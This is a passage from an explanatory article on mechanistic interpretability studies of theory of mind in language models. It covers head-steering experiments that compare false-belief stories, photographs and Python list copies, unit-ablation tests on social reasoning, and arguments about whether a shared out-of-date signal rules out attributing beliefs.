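Much the same heads matter in all three cases, but they might still carry different signals in each. To test this, the researchers took 22 of the heads that carried the out-of-date signal for beliefs and found the direction that separated outdated records from current ones, once for each kind of record. They then steered the model with each direction. The table gives the effect as a share of what the direction from the same kind of prompt achieved:

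| Prompts steered | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Python direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Directions that the researchers found without using any text about Alice's beliefs can therefore change the model's answer about what she will do. Applying the same directions to the wrong attention heads had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model's answers about beliefs depend on a signal it also uses for photographs and code.

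The other two rows show that the signal differs across the three cases. Belief answers may have been the easiest to move because the researchers chose the 22 heads for their effect on beliefs. They took only the direction from the other kind of prompt and scaled it to match the prompts they were steering, so the 111% figure means that the photograph direction works well on beliefs, not that the model's own signal is stronger for photographs.

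### What the out-of-date signal represents

In all the stories about beliefs and photographs, the outdated location comes first, so a signal for "choose the place mentioned first" would have produced many of the same results. Sahin and colleagues tested for this in Python by writing programs in which the correct answer appeared at the same position whether or not b was a copy. Patching the heads still shifted the model's preference about 89% to 99% as much as in programs without this control. Position therefore explains little of the effect in Python, but they did not run the same check on the stories.

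A copied list can still match the original on some items, so another experiment could separate the effect of copying from the effect of a changed item. The heads' outputs depended on whether b was a separate copy, and hardly at all on whether the item had changed. For the heads chosen on belief stories, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.05, each controlling for the other. The outputs also varied with the item's position in the list, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that the heads signal that a record is separate more than that it is wrong. If the signal works the same way for beliefs, it should be active once Alice has driven away, even if the truck never moves.

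The signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads' attention. When Alice had a false belief, these heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old street and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories made them attend more to the current street. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal selects either the old value or the current one, which a lookback then retrieves.

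Information about Alice's belief probably also reaches the answer in other ways, because the model switched to the current street in only 5% of these stories. Adding the difference to true-belief stories made it switch to the old street in 31% of them.

The experiments used three story templates, each with a single change and two possible places. With only two places, it is hard to tell whether the signal picks out Alice's record or just makes the later heads favour the older place. A story with three places, or one in which Alice and Bob have different outdated beliefs, would help show which is happening. Sahin and colleagues also steered only Qwen and did not test stories in which a character receives several pieces of news.

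The conclusions became more cautious as the work went on. In an undergraduate thesis from June, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) argues against a mechanism specific to minds. The thesis covers beliefs and photographs but not Python. The November paper has more evidence for a general mechanism but leaves open whether the model also has belief-specific ones.

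### Searching for theory-of-mind units

Other researchers have looked for specialised parts with a method from brain imaging. To find a region for some ability, neuroscientists compare brain activity during a task that needs the ability with activity during a similar task that does not. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to the individual numbers, or units, in a language model's layers. They did not find strong evidence of units for theory of mind, but they had only a small set of stories.

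In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested with 1,400 stories whether language models use the same parts for theory of mind and for understanding implied meaning, such as irony and indirect requests. A listener often has to work out what a speaker intends, so the two abilities might depend on the same internal model of other people's minds.

They first tested 48 models on existing questions. Models that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on implied meaning (r = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores predicted implied-meaning scores better than scores on grammar and simple inference did. This fits the idea of a common mechanism, but models that are good at one difficult task tend to be good at others.

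To test for a causal effect, Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write new stories based on earlier brain-imaging experiments, including Saxe and Kanwisher's belief and photograph stories. In 20 models, they recorded each unit's activation just before the answer and used a t-test to find units that responded differently to stories about mental states and to control stories. They set the units that differed most, at most 1% of the total, to zero and tested the models again. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of units that responded almost identically to both kinds of story.

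| Test | Fall after zeroing the theory-of-mind units | How much larger than after zeroing the comparison units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Implied meaning | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Grammar and simple inference | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | – |

The figures are regression coefficients with 95% intervals. If they are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression, a fall of 0.25 would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to about 64%. The difference of 0.06 from the comparison units would be only about one percentage point. Zeroing random units in a network tends to do some damage, so the second column is the better measure of what the theory-of-mind units contribute, which seems to be real but small.

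Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that zeroing the units would harm performance on implied meaning more than on grammar and simple inference. The difference was in that direction, but the interval included zero (0.17, from −0.07 to 0.41). In a further test on 13 models, the units found with belief stories mattered about as much for tracking which box contained what as for those stories. Performance on analogies fell less consistently.

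These units may therefore help the model keep track of things in general. A story about what Emily believes and a story about an old bus timetable differ in many ways besides the presence of a mind, and a t-test will select units that respond to any of these differences. Units found by comparing ironic and deceptive remarks with literal ones did not have the predicted effect, which is also puzzling because they should be the most relevant to implied meaning.

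### The argument from generality

Some people will take the results of Sahin and colleagues to show that language models have no theory of mind. The argument might go like this:

1. A model answers false-belief questions with a mechanism that registers whether a record is out of date and fetches the old or current value accordingly.
2. The mechanism does the same job for photographs and Python lists.
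3. Photographs and lists have no mental states, so the mechanism does not attribute mental states when it deals with them.
4. Therefore it does not attribute mental states when it deals with Alice.
5. Therefore the model has no theory of mind.

The first two premises have good support, at least for simple stories, but the step from 3 to 4 is much weaker. People use subtraction to work out how far the temperature has fallen and how much money a friend owes. The second result is still a debt because of where the numbers came from and how people use the answer. Similarly, an out-of-date signal could be part of attributing a belief to Alice if the model connects it to her and uses it to predict what she'll do.

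Applied to people, the argument could imply that they lack theory of mind too. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, accepts that a child needs general abilities such as language and working memory to pass a false-belief task, and asks whether the child needs anything special as well. If Callejas and colleagues are right about the temporoparietal junction, perhaps the child does not. We would not conclude from this that people have no idea what others believe, only that they work it out with general-purpose mechanisms.

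If a mechanism for handling outdated records is enough to pass a false-belief test, a system with no understanding of minds might pass too. A correct answer about Alice and the truck is therefore weaker evidence of theory of mind than it seemed.

Better evidence would come from questions that have no counterpart for photographs. In the truck story, Alice wants tacos, so she goes wherever she thinks the truck is, and the model can answer without using information about what she wants. Suppose instead that she is avoiding Bob and has to drive down either Elm Avenue or Juniper Lane. If she thinks he's on Elm, she should take Juniper. The out-of-date signal would be the same as before, but the model would have to combine it with her wish to avoid Bob to get the answer right. Researchers could then steer the signal to change where she thinks Bob is, and see whether the model predicts that she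 takes the other street.

### Whether belief-specific circuits remain unfound

Step 5 of the argument assumes that the model has no other relevant mechanism. The evidence for this is weak, because Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token. By then, the model may already have computed that Alice missed the move. The clues are quite different in the three cases: Alice is out of sight, the photographer has already taken the picture, or the program contains the word "copy". The model has to convert each kind of clue into the common signal, and the part that handles what people can see might be specific to minds. The lookback experiments traced information about who could see whom to much earlier layers and words.

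The scores for individual heads also allow for some specialisation. In Qwen, 49 heads had a significant effect for beliefs and 19 for photographs, so at least 30 passed the threshold for beliefs but not for photographs. But the threshold was stricter for photographs, and in Gemma more heads had a significant effect for photographs (47) than for beliefs (38). The scores for beliefs also correlated more strongly with those for Python than with those for photographs, which does not suggest that minds are special.

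To make a convincing case for a belief-specific circuit, researchers would have to show that removing some heads makes the model fail questions about what Alice believes but not equally difficult questions about photographs. They should also patch the words that describe what she sees, where a specialised mechanism seems most likely to be. Until someone runs these experiments, the possibility of an undiscovered circuit is a reason not to accept step 5, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

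### Whether reuse across social tasks points to a model of minds

Perhaps researchers should look for reuse instead of specialisation. Someone with a model of other people's minds would use it to predict where Alice will drive, to recognise that a friend is being ironic and to judge whether a colleague meant to cause harm. If a language model used one mechanism for all three tasks, this would be some evidence that it represents their shared dependence on someone's mental state, rather than using a separate trick for each.

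The results of Tsvilodub and colleagues fit this idea but give it little support. The same units also help the models remember what is in a box, and stories about beliefs and implied meaning both require a reader to keep track of people and things. Reuse would be stronger evidence if it were limited to tasks about minds. To test this, researchers could look for units that affect belief questions but not questions about boxes or photographs, zero only those, and see whether the model still recognises irony.
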